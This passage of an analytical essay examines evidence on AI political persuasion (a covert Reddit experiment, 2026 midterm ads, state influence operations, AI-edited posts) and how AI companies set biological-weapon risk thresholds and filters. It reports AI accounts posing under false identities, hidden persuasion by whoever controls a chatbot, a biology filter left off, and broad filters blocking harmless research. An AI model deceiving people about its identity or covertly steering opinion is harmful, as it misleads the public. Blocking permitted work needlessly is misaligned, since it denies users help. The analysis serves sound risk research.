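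It also depended on lies. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts. They used a language model to label the comments and checked samples of the labels. About 43% of comments claimed an identity, such as a profession or a background. The false identities included a trauma victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Nearly 65% of comments appealed to personal experience, which a language model doesn't have, and 75% cited outside sources.

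Jaidka and Ahmed compare these figures with earlier research on the forum, which found that most human counterarguments make no claim to authority. But the public archive doesn't record which condition each comment belonged to, and the analysis doesn't test which tactics earned deltas. The false identities may have produced much or very little of the effect. An experiment with honest accounts could have shown how persuasive the arguments were by themselves.

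The forum's users had not consented to the experiment and learned of it only after it had ended. According to Pursuit, the university's ethics board had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers never sought approval for their switch to personalised replies. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that Reddit called the study "improper and highly unethical".

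The university formally warned the principal investigator. It initially defended publication, saying that the study's insights were important and its risks minimal, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers then decided not to publish, and the ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The strongest evidence of AI persuasion outside the laboratory is therefore a brief summary of an unpublished study that researchers cannot ethically repeat in the same form.

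### What the 2026 midterms can show

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated ads. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found close to 300 such ads and more than $187 million in spending on them, up from about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of the ads, but Democrats won by a landslide. The winners included James Talarico in Texas, who had been shown in one AI-generated video drawing on a Bible with a crayon.

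*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes this as evidence that AI persuasion fails in the real world. If AI messages had changed minds, voters should have swung late towards the party that paid for most of the messages, a shift that polls would have partly missed. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is a reasonable argument against very large effects, but it can't rule out ordinary ones. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Parties often spend most where they are in trouble, so heavy spending and bad results can go together even when the spending helps. Political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than a percentage point, and a polling error of four points could easily hide that. Polls can be wrong for many reasons unrelated to advertising, such as misjudging who will vote.

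The advertisements also differed from the conversations that have persuaded people so well in experiments. Everyone who watches an AI-generated video sees the same thing, and AI mainly changes how a campaign makes it. CNA reports that many of these videos altered real footage or showed scenes too absurd to believe, which may have made voters see them as manipulative. A well-made conversation and a badly made video could have opposite effects even if the same model produced both.

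Some campaigns did use conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that text voters using campaign-approved material. One firm, Vector Political, sent 3 million texts, which led to about 35,000 conversations (roughly 1.2% of the number sent). Not all such conversations are meant to persuade. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, said he used the chatbots to make people feel listened to.

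Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of contacted voters responded, and 10% to 20% of those who responded stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At most, then, about one in 300 contacted voters stayed that long. A text exchange can include long pauses, so an hour of conversation may not mean an hour of attention.

These numbers are too small for us to judge from an election result whether the conversations worked. If all 35,000 of Vector's conversations had been as effective as Kalla's open conversation, they would have changed about 7,350 people's answers on a policy, spread over many races. A campaign could get much better evidence by randomly leaving some voters off its texting list and surveying both groups afterwards. It could also check public records to see whether the people it texted were more likely to vote.

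### State operations that few people see

Governments that run covert influence campaigns have strong motives to use persuasive models and few scruples about doing so, but evidence so far suggests that they struggle to find readers. OpenAI's first report on the subject described five operations that had used its models. According to Tadepalli, none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

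Results were similar before the midterms. The research firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. A campaign linked to Iran had published about 100 articles under invented names since July 2025, most of them about relations between the US and Iran. The Russian operation Doppelgänger targeted American, Israeli and French elections at once, with more than 150,000 posts on X and over 1,000 automated accounts to promote them, according to the security firm Alethea. CNA gives no audience figures for Doppelgänger, so the number of posts shows only that they were easy to produce.

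These are the operations that investigators caught, and the least skilful may be the easiest to catch. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts may have gone unnoticed. Tadepalli also asks whether anyone has ever seen a bot account change a person's mind, but people who didn't recognise the account as a bot couldn't report it. During four months of the Zurich experiment, no user of r/ChangeMyView raised concerns that AI had written the comments.

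It seems less likely that a hidden operation has reached tens of millions of people, because they would see its messages even if they didn't know who sponsored them. Smaller operations may still matter if an influencer or politician repeats their claims. Saifuddin Ahmed, who worked on the analysis of the Zurich comments, told CNA that most small operations fail to reach an audience, but can have more impact when trusted figures share their material.

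### From a million texts to a few hundred people

A large effect in an experiment can become a small one in a campaign. For a rough calculation, suppose a campaign texts a million people about a policy.

| Stage | Assumed rate | Source of the rate | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | | | 1,000,000 |
| Have a conversation | 1.17% | CBS News | 11,667 |
| Change their answer because of it | 21% | Kalla | 2,450 |
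| Still hold the new view months later | 14% | Hackenburg and colleagues | 343 |

The three rates come from different people in different situations, and multiplying them assumes that all three would apply to one group in one situation. The first comes from American voters who received unexpected texts from campaigns. The 21% comes from people who had agreed to take part in a study, and it applies to one economic policy. The 14% comes from the British follow-up by Hackenburg's team. It describes average movement on a 100-point scale, so it may differ from the share of converts who stay converted.

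Some of these assumptions probably make the total too high. People who reply to a campaign's text may already agree with it, and they can stop replying. Changing an opinion on a policy is also easier than changing a vote. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that one voting intention in 25 changed in the American election experiment. At that rate, the 11,667 conversations would change about 470 intentions. Even those might not become votes, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that effects on attitudes did not predict effects on actions.

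The last step may underestimate how many people stay persuaded when a campaign texts them shortly before election day. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, which would leave roughly 900 to 1,000 people instead of 343. That could change the result of a very close race, but not of most races.

### Does exposure matter more than persuasiveness?

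The biggest loss in the table comes before anyone reads an argument, because about 99 people in 100 don't have a conversation. Doubling either the reply rate or the effect of each conversation would add 2,450 people. But the reply rate could in principle rise more than eightyfold, while the effect, now 21%, can't rise even fivefold because it can't exceed 100%. A campaign would therefore gain more from finding a way to start conversations than from using a more capable model.

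*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) makes this case for persuasion in general, arguing that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most experiments avoid this difficulty by making sure that people see the message.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, treats persuasion as two steps: a person has to receive a message and then accept it. Chen's team estimates that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. That saving is worthwhile, but chatbots don't make it cheaper to get a stranger's attention.

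The argument is weaker when people come to the chatbot themselves, as more than a billion now do, because no campaign has to pay for their attention. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. This is convincing for a campaign that has to draw people into each conversation. But if hidden persuasion really shifts answers by 1 percentage point, it would change 10,000 answers among a million regular users, four times as many as the million texts would, and 10 million among a billion users.

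That calculation is uncertain because the true effect could be zero and most users may never discuss the policy. It also applies only to someone who controls what the chatbot writes. A political party can't secretly change the instructions of a company's chatbot, but the company can, and so can a government or an intruder with enough power over it. The danger from weak hidden persuasion therefore comes from a few organisations with enormous audiences, unlike strong open persuasion, which is a danger because many campaigns with small audiences can use it.

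### When models rewrite what people post

A chatbot can also influence opinion without anyone intending it to. Social media sites have offered tools that rewrite a user's post or explain someone else's, and a small change to each post could add up. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute had nine models draft or improve posts on 13 disputed topics. They told the models to keep the original voice and meaning.

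All of the models shifted the opinions the posts expressed, often in the same direction. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* (2026) lists shifts towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and away from atheism and the death penalty. A model's stated opinion doesn't reliably predict these shifts. The models expressed positive views of atheism when asked directly, but tended to make posts about it more negative.

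To see how the shifts could spread, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a standard mathematical model of opinion. At each step, people's views become a weighted average of their original opinion and what their contacts appear to think. The weight on the original opinion is their stubbornness, *s*. AI editing changes what the contacts appear to think. If an edit keeps a fraction *m* of the original opinion and replaces the rest with the AI's own leaning, then under some simplifying assumptions the final shift in average opinion is the immediate shift multiplied by

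(1 − *s*) ÷ [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*)].

The multiplier can exceed 1 because the edits repeat. An edited post moves its readers slightly, and when they write their own posts, AI moves those a little further. If *m* is 0.9, the final shift is about 1.9 times the immediate one when *s* is 0.3, and about 4.7 times when *s* is 0.1. Simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them using AI to edit their posts, produced final shifts of up to 8.9 times the immediate one.

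Whether this would happen in reality depends mostly on how stubborn people are, which is *s* in the model. With *m* at 0.9, the multiplier falls below 1 once *s* passes about 0.47, and it is only about 0.24 when *s* is 0.8. So for edits this light, the network amplifies the AI's leaning only if people give more weight to what their contacts post than to their own original view. That may be true of an unfamiliar topic, but it seems unlikely for abortion, the example that Tsirtsis and colleagues examine most closely. The simulation doesn't measure whether real people change their minds. It also assumes that people who use the tool accept every edit. The writing study by Röttger and colleagues gives that assumption some support, since people changed only 23% of the AI versions they received.

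A platform's instructions can also make a model favor one side. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the "Explain this post" feature on X, which uses the model Grok to give readers background, and applied it to 78 posts about abortion. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it. When the researchers removed X's four guidelines one at a time, the imbalance was no longer statistically significant without the guideline about challenging mainstream narratives.

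The audit measured what Grok wrote, not whether readers changed their minds. X could find out by showing the explanations to a random half of its users and surveying both halves a few months later. Comparing individual users would miss any effect that spreads from person to person, so a fuller test would turn the feature on for some whole communities and off for others. Outside researchers can't run either experiment without X's help.

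## How do companies and governments turn this evidence into judgements of risk and benefit?

A trial shows how much a model changes people's chance of success at a task. Judging the risk takes two more numbers: how many people would try to cause harm, and how much damage each success would do. The harm a model adds is then roughly

attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm per success.

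Suppose a thousand novices try something dangerous, and a model raises each novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. Their expected successes rise from one to two. If ten experts also try, and the model raises each expert's chance from 5% to 15%, their expected successes rise from 0.5 to 1.5. The model adds one expected success in each group, although it doubles the novices' chance and triples the experts'.

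The gain among experts is much easier to detect than the gain among novices. For 80% power, a trial would need about 140 people per group to detect the experts' gain and more than 23,000 per group to detect the novices' gain. Trials of ordinary size can therefore miss a gain among novices that matters as much as one they could detect among experts.

The formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed, but more people may try something once it gets easier. If the model also doubled the number of novices who tried, their expected successes would rise from one to four.

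Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made this kind of calculation for individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. He imagined a future AI that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus in a laboratory and helps people write workable attack plans. Without new safeguards, he estimated, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work put the rise at 0.1% to 0.6%. All of them were very uncertain, and Righetti's 90% range for the chance with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%.

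Under Righetti's assumptions, most of the increase comes from science and engineering graduates. We can estimate each group's capable attempts a year by multiplying the number of people by the share who could make a virus and the share of those who would try. People with PhDs in laboratory biology account for about half of these attempts without AI. With AI, their share falls to about a tenth, and science and engineering graduates account for about 70%. If AI helped the PhDs as much as he assumes but helped no one else, capable attempts would rise by only about half.

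Righetti's estimate depends heavily on the assumed 10-point gain among graduates. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found no clear gain on its three core tasks, and its results suggest that a gain above about 7 points is unlikely. Models from mid-2025 therefore probably helped less than Righetti assumed, though later models may help as much.

The risk from weapons that nobody has made before is even harder to quantify. Anthropic tried to do so in its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers from all its models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group would try to make such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that the weapon would then be used or released. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and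 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade as a high overall estimate and cites others as low as 1 in 20,000. Ten such groups would give the same figures.

Mowshowitz thinks several of these probabilities are too low. He also argues that a country confident of success would be much more likely to try. If so, a model that makes success more likely also makes attempts more likely, so multiplying fixed probabilities understates the model's effect.

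The range matters because the harm could be so large. Anthropic cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that COVID-19 cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output. If a new weapon did the same damage, the expected loss would be between about $70 million and $28 billion a year. Of these two figures, only the higher would justify very expensive precautions.

### Anthropic's two levels

Because these estimates are so uncertain, companies rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

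A model reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. With the model, this team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026, according to the policy's change log. The threshold had covered any model that could "significantly help" groups such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to the change when the August Risk Report appeared. In that report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give such groups significant uplift, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold.

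Under the old wording, the same finding might have put the models over the threshold, so the revision made the threshold harder to reach in that respect. It also made it easier to reach in another, because the new wording includes weapons that could do damage comparable to that of COVID-19, while the old wording covered only those that could do damage "far beyond" it. Anthropic says the revision better matches the threat it is worried about.

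Mowshowitz accepts expert replacement as a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a new weapon. He also expects companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless, which defeats the purpose of committing in advance. Only weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced groups, which gives some support to this objection.

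Crossing CB-2 would change less than this dispute suggests. If a model crosses it, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It has already extended those protections for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 without declaring that either model crossed the threshold. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt security that could stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard if other companies don't.

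### A line without a number

Anthropic is not fully confident that Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-1, but it treats the model as if it does. It placed Mythos 5.1, and later Mythos 5.2, below CB-2.

Mythos 5.1 did very well on the automated tests, so they don't explain that decision. In one test, it analysed a set of RNA sequences and designed new ones about as well as the best of 57 skilled people who had tried the same task. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the model may be capable of more.

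Anthropic relied instead on the judgement of people who had worked with the model. They found that it rarely had new ideas, built on weak plans without challenging them and sometimes misreported what a paper had found. On a scale from 0 to 4, biology experts gave its help a median score of 2, the score for help that saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has given any model a 4, which means help comparable to a world-leading expert's.

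Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 belongs below CB-2, but wants to know what result would have put it above. Graders estimated that it saved users more time than an earlier model did, but Anthropic has not said how much time saved would be too much. Mowshowitz doubts that this method will catch a dangerous jump in advance.

In its first planning trials, Anthropic set a 2.8-fold gain as the level that called for stronger safeguards. The gain with Claude Opus 4 was just below that level, but Anthropic strengthened the safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them. That was sensible, since with so few participants the true gain could easily have been above 2.8.

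This is a good reason not to base the decision on one number. Anthropic gives another reason in its change log, which is that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be too strict. But if no result is enough to show that a model has crossed the risk threshold, a company under pressure to release the model can always find a reason to say it hasn't.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on how many obstacles to making a weapon the model has reduced. A company could also use its existing scale, for example by promising that if a quarter of its experts ever gave a model a 4, an outside panel would decide whether the model had reached CB-2. This would keep expert judgement but make it harder to explain away a worrying result.

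A company can judge a model's ability correctly and still misjudge the risk if the model's safeguards are not working. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. Anthropic later used another model to search these exchanges, and staff read the most suspicious ones that had no obvious explanation. It found no clearly concerning misuse. But it raised its estimate of the biological risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", and it now thinks other undiscovered gaps are more likely.

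### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the line

OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which it rewrote in April 2025. Google DeepMind sets out its own in its Frontier Safety Framework, which it revised in September 2025. The table compares those versions with Anthropic's current policy.

| Company | Help with known weapons | Help with new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Replaces world-leading specialists for a well-resourced team |
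| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Google DeepMind | One level for both: help for groups with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | |

OpenAI and Anthropic define their lower levels almost identically, and both have applied the matching safeguards as a precaution, without proof that a model had reached the level. OpenAI first did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can do tasks on a computer.

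Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, so applying it requires estimating how many people would try to cause harm and how much damage they would do. Expected harm is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but no test of a model can provide those estimates. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds on its tests, intended to give a warning before a model reaches the level itself. These serve much the same purpose as the proposed warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2.

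The companies also differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A fixed comparison prevents small steps from hiding a large change. If five successive models each add 2 percentage points to a novice's chance of success, no single step looks alarming, but together they add 10 points.

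A fixed comparison can also overstate the benefit of withholding one model, because people may be able to get the same help from a competitor's. Anthropic therefore distinguishes marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to that from other developers' models, from absolute risk, which is the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Marginal risk is more relevant to a single release, while absolute risk is more relevant to rules for the whole industry.

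### Should persuasion have a threshold?

The companies disagree more about persuasion than about biology. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, autonomy and weapons. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the April 2025 version and said it would instead deal with it through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

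OpenAI's new framework tracks a risk only if, among other conditions, OpenAI can measure it and it could cause severe harm that would be either sudden or impossible to remedy. Political persuasion fits these conditions poorly because most of its effect fades within months and there is little evidence of sudden, large effects outside experiments.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could use it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. The company said the threshold puts into practice its research on how manipulation works.

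The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues on public policy, finance and health show how Google DeepMind tests for manipulation. The model could manipulate people when told to. Results differed between topics and countries, so a reassuring result on health in the UK is weak evidence about investment advice in India. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its model Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold for manipulation.

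A changed answer in these tests does not establish that severe harm would follow. To judge that, Google DeepMind also has to estimate how many people would have such conversations in real life, how long the effects would last and what people would do as a result. A threshold based only on average opinion change would be a poor substitute for these estimates, because several models already shift opinions by more than 10 points in a single conversation.

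The EU reached a third position in July 2025 with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The last category covers models that help distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, and the code mentions damage to democracy and fundamental rights. This is broader than OpenAI's idea of severe harm, because an election can be unfair without anyone dying or losing money.

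OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the EU code. OpenAI therefore agreed to assess manipulation for Europe a few months after removing persuasion from its own framework. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's scaling policy also has no threshold for persuasion, but the company describes how it meets the code in a separate compliance document. Anthropic also investigates misuse, and its September 2026 threat report includes influence operations as one of seven kinds of harm.

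OpenAI has the better argument about campaigns that use its models. Their effects build up slowly enough for investigators to find and stop some of them after they start, whereas intervening that late would not work for an epidemic. But rules for customers don't prevent secret changes to the chatbot by the company or anyone who gains control of it. Outside audits of a chatbot's instructions and training would address that danger more directly than a limit on how persuasive a model may be.

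### The cost of blocking biology questions

Safeguards reduce risk partly by making a model less useful. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'Access versus catastrophe'*. Blocked questions went to the less capable Claude Opus 5. Some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless work.

Anthropic made the filter broad because dangerous and beneficial biology overlap. Research on snake venom, for example, led to the blood-pressure drug captopril. According to Constantin, the company believes that people with bad intentions exploit this overlap by presenting dangerous requests as ordinary research.

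Most of the questions blocked by even an accurate filter will be harmless, because harmful ones are so rare. Suppose that ten biology questions in a million come from people planning an attack. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. The filter may still be worthwhile if stopping an attack could save thousands of lives and a blocked user loses a few minutes, but it is harder to justify if it delays medical research.

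In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that safeguards against every use relevant to new weapons could seriously hinder beneficial research, and that it wasn't clear they would pass a cost-benefit test. It then applied expanded safeguards to the Mythos 5 generation despite these concerns, and has since been narrowing what they block.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced an update that reduced the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The reduction was mostly in everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, while work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained restricted. In early testing of Fable 5.2 that November, biology blocks fell by about a further 40% compared with Fable 5.1, though the filters still stop most biology research tasks. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust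 as the previous ones.

These percentages measure how often questions are blocked, not how much the blocking harms research. A student whose question about cells goes to Opus 5 probably gets an equally good answer, while a scientist working on a difficult vaccine problem may lose the help that makes the newer model valuable. To measure that harm, Anthropic could give verified researchers the same tasks and randomly assign them to the filtered or unfiltered model. The difference in their results would show how much uplift legitimate users lose because of the safeguards.

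Access programmes try to restore this benefit by checking the person asking instead of the question. In February 2026, one life sciences company could obtain up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's filters, and a few hundred other people had exemptions, not counting users with US security clearances. Anthropic grants exemptions to individual employees who need them, not to whole organisations. With Fable 5.1, it introduced a biology access programme developed with the US government. Organisations can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI has a programme for vetted developers of pandemic-preparedness tools.

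In the risk calculation, vetting lowers the share of users who would try to cause harm but leaves the model's capability unchanged. This works only if the checks provide evidence of users' intentions, and a degree or a university address provides little. The people in the biological misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed in September were scientific researchers. Vetting may also favour large companies over small laboratories and scientists in poorer countries, who have fewer ways to prove who they are.

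Some precautions restrict researchers less than filters on AI models do. AI companies and scientists have urged the US government to require screening of all synthetic DNA orders, including checks on the customer, but Congress has not passed such a law. Screening would leave scientists free to ask a model whatever they like. It would also apply to people using a model without safeguards, whom filters on Claude or ChatGPT don't affect.

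### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In autumn 2026, the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which the Hindustan Times describes as the world's first. The lab aims to use AI to understand diseases and speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines, and to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and plans to offer it trusted access to its Gemini and specialised science models.

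It makes sense to pursue both aims in one place because they depend on much of the same evidence. A trial of how much a model helps trained biologists in a laboratory measures a benefit for medicine, but the same help would be a risk with different users. A lab that works on vaccines will also notice when safeguards get in the way of its work, while a purely defensive organisation might not.

The funding creates a conflict of interest, since up to two-thirds of it would come from companies whose models the lab may have to criticise. The lab could reduce this conflict by publishing its methods before each study and its results afterwards, whatever they show.

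It could also afford the missing research. About 2% of the government's contribution would pay for another trial the size of the one with 153 novices. A trial with experienced biologists would test the group that CB-2 is about. If some used a model with its safeguards on and others used the same model with them off, the trial could also measure how much the safeguards reduce the model's usefulness.
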